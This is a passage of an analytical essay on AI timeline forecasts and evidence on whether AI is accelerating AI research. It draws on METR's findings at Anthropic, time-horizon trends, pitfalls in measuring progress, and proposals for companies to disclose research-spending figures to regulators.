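Todd's very rough estimate is a 40% chance of a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30% to a medium scenario, in which this happens before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long plateau. These figures assume no major pause, and he says they can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

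His scenarios differ mainly in their dates, so they don't match the five paths one to one. AI could have transformative effects by 2029 simply because the old trend continued, and the medium scenario includes both gradual slowing and a later acceleration.

Todd's probabilities imply only a fairly small fall in the yearly chance of a breakthrough around 2030, although he expects a substantial fall. If the fast scenario covers the period to the end of 2029, its 40% probability works out at about 15% a year. If that scenario doesn't happen, the medium scenario has an even chance over the following six years, or about 11% a year. Todd's numbers are too rough to give a reliable size for the drop, but they suggest that the chance of a breakthrough would still be good for several years after chips and researchers run short.

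Other forecasts differ by decades:

- The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder around 2027–2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later.
- The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, their median year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

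Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the AI Futures Project expects AI to meet a similar standard by about 2033, so the forecasts differ mostly because of real disagreement about progress, not different definitions. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

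Few surveys ask about acceleration directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite one that METR published in August 2025, which asked whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both kinds of forecast could be right, because AI could do all the work of building a successor without tripling the speed of progress.

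### What each path predicts

Combinations of measurements distinguish the paths more clearly than any single measurement does. The figures below assume that growth in compute falls to about 1.6-fold a year on the slower paths. Research uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies its users' research output.

| Path | Compute growth | Efficiency gains | Capability index | Research uplift | AI revenue |
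|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early acceleration | Still fast | Larger every year | Well above 14 points a year and rising | Rises with each new model | Grows faster, perhaps after a delay |
| Old trend continues | Falls | Rise enough to compensate | About 14 points a year | Rises steadily | Keeps growing about threefold a year |
| Gradual slowing | Falls | Steady at first, then smaller | 5 to 10 points a year | Rises slowly | Grows more slowly |
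| Slowing, then acceleration | Falls, may recover | Shrink, then grow | Slows, then speeds up | Slow rise, then a rapid one | Slows, then speeds up |
| Long plateau | Falls to the pace of chip improvements or below | Shrink for years | Less than 5 points a year | Stalls on messy research | Levels off |
| Chosen slowdown | Stock grows, training runs don't | Shrink at companies that pause | Stalls, then rebounds | May stay high where companies allow it | Can keep growing from existing models |

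The most convincing evidence for acceleration would be capabilities improving at least as fast as before while compute growth slowed. Rapid compute growth can explain rapid progress without much help from AI, but once that growth slows, the gains have to come from better methods. If research uplift rose at the same time and the human workforce did not grow faster, AI would be the most likely source of those methods.

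Even this evidence could be explained by a single human discovery if it lasted only a year or two. Human researchers did most of the work behind the speed-up from reinforcement learning, and another method with as large an effect could keep the index rising for that long. Two or three years of undiminished progress would be much harder to explain this way.

Released models also lag behind the chips that companies are buying. Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI added about a year to her estimate of when a slowdown would appear, because a product can be released long after its training run starts. If compute growth fell in 2028, the models released that year would mostly reflect earlier conditions.

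A slowdown also takes a while to show up in time horizons. Suppose the doubling time rises from four months to eight. After eight months, the horizon will be half as long as the old trend predicts. If each estimate can be off by a factor of two in either direction, the ranges for the two trends will overlap for 16 months.

### The latest readings

Public tests show fast and fairly steady progress. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 about 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the average since September 2024.

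By September, the best models could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours, which was about the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

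Models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing useful tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result is direct evidence that AI can't yet take over this task.

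The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's examination of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

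If these estimates are right, AI's help adds about 80% to the old pace. In the earlier example, slower growth in compute cut the index's yearly rise from 16 points to 5, a loss of about 70%. AI's present help could roughly make up for that loss if it didn't shrink when compute for experiments became scarcer. At the low end of METR's range, it would make up for only about a third of the loss.

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Its finding and METR's can both be right, because METR's range includes values well below 2 and METR counted newer, unreleased models. On Anthropic's index, METR estimated a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the unreleased models, gave a factor of 1.7.

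The unreleased models matter a great deal because, as thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation for Mythos's unusually high scores is a larger pretraining run. METR's result surprised people who study the question closely, which makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

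METR's two November publications are also hard to reconcile. If time horizons keep up with other capabilities, doubling the pace of progress should have cut their doubling time from about four months to two, but METR's update puts it at 3.6 months. The update may differ because it covers several companies' public models over a longer period, or Anthropic's index may exaggerate the change. METR warns that the index measures easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

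OpenAI's figures from everyday research are less dramatic. In September, it said its systems could do the work of a research intern, meaning well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

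Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the best-known forecasts. The length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam's explanation is that tests tend to use clear-cut tasks, because a computer has to grade them, while real work is messier.

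Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that time horizons translate directly into research output. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because it covers only four months and the set of tasks wasn't fixed. Employees probably give better models harder work, which can hold down the success rate while the models improve. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures.

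### What can make the readings misleading

A test stops measuring progress once models get almost everything right, because their scores have little room to rise. Models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, just over a year after its release. An index that relied on old tests would therefore show a plateau even if AI were improving faster than ever.

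Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week requires 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the current pace. But METR changed its tasks in between, so some of the difference may come from the new tasks. Running the same older models on both sets of tasks would show how much.

Measures of coding are especially easy to mistake for measures of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal polls in October, some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Yet METR estimates that the company's overall progress is about twice as fast. These numbers can all be accurate. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only twice as fast. METR treats the polls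 as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered them with little thought.

Anthropic also reports the share of its research that AI does with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share leaves out work in which AI assists people, which staff told METR was still the main way AI contributed. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how the models rate work could alter the reported share even if the work stayed the same.

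Outsiders can't check most of METR's findings about Anthropic either. The company could remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Its report is better evidence than a company's own claims, though readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

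### What companies could disclose

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report standard figures to regulators and independent auditors. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which figures to report. The table combines their proposals with requests from Cunningham and colleagues.

| What companies would report | What it would help to settle |
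|---|---|
| How research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI researchers | The returns to research effort |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Whether progress comes from more compute or better methods |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether efficiency would keep improving if training runs stopped growing |
| AI's share of research contributions | Whether AI speeds up research or mainly programming |
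| Delays from experiments, training runs, missing data and human-only tasks | Which obstacle would limit an acceleration |
| How companies approve and supervise internal AI, and any incidents | Whether people are losing control of the research |

The breakdown of spending is probably the most valuable item. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its budget efficiently, the growth of its total research effort is an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending:

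growth of research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth rate of each input)

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by this number then gives the return to total research effort. Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on staff, 50% on compute for experiments and 10% on running AI researchers. These inputs grow 2-fold, 3.3-fold and 100-fold a year. Research effort then grows at a continuous rate of

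0.4 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 3.3 + 0.1 × ln 100 = 1.33

If efficiency triples each year, the return is ln 3 / 1.33, or about 0.8. Someone who didn't know about the AI researchers would divide the budget between staff and experiments and get about 1.1. That error would lower the estimated threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from a 19% gain in research effort per index point to 14%, making acceleration seem closer than it is.

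The share spent on running AI researchers would also show how much a better model adds to research effort. In another calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, each extra index point raises research effort by that share multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. The multiplier reflects how much more computing a weaker model needs to match a better one. With a 10% share, a point adds only 1.5% to 3%. The share would have to be at least 50% to reach their 15% threshold.

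The 50% is only a rough guide, because the multiplier comes from old studies of different tasks. Still, a rapid rise in AI researchers' share of the budget would be one of the clearest signs that the feedback loop was getting stronger. The 100-fold increase in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute is such a sign, but outsiders can't interpret it properly without knowing how large the share is.

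Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret. Anthropic said the material it removed from METR's report could speed up other AI developers. Publishing growth rates and shares of spending would reveal much less than publishing training methods, and auditors could check the details in private. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, with the strictest rules for those whose AI is best at AI research.

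Reports would also have to be frequent. Gan cites an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from an automated coder to outperforming top human experts in every field. It gets halfway only after about 15 months and covers the rest in three. A company that reported once a year could publish figures showing moderate progress, and its AI could outperform those experts before the next report.
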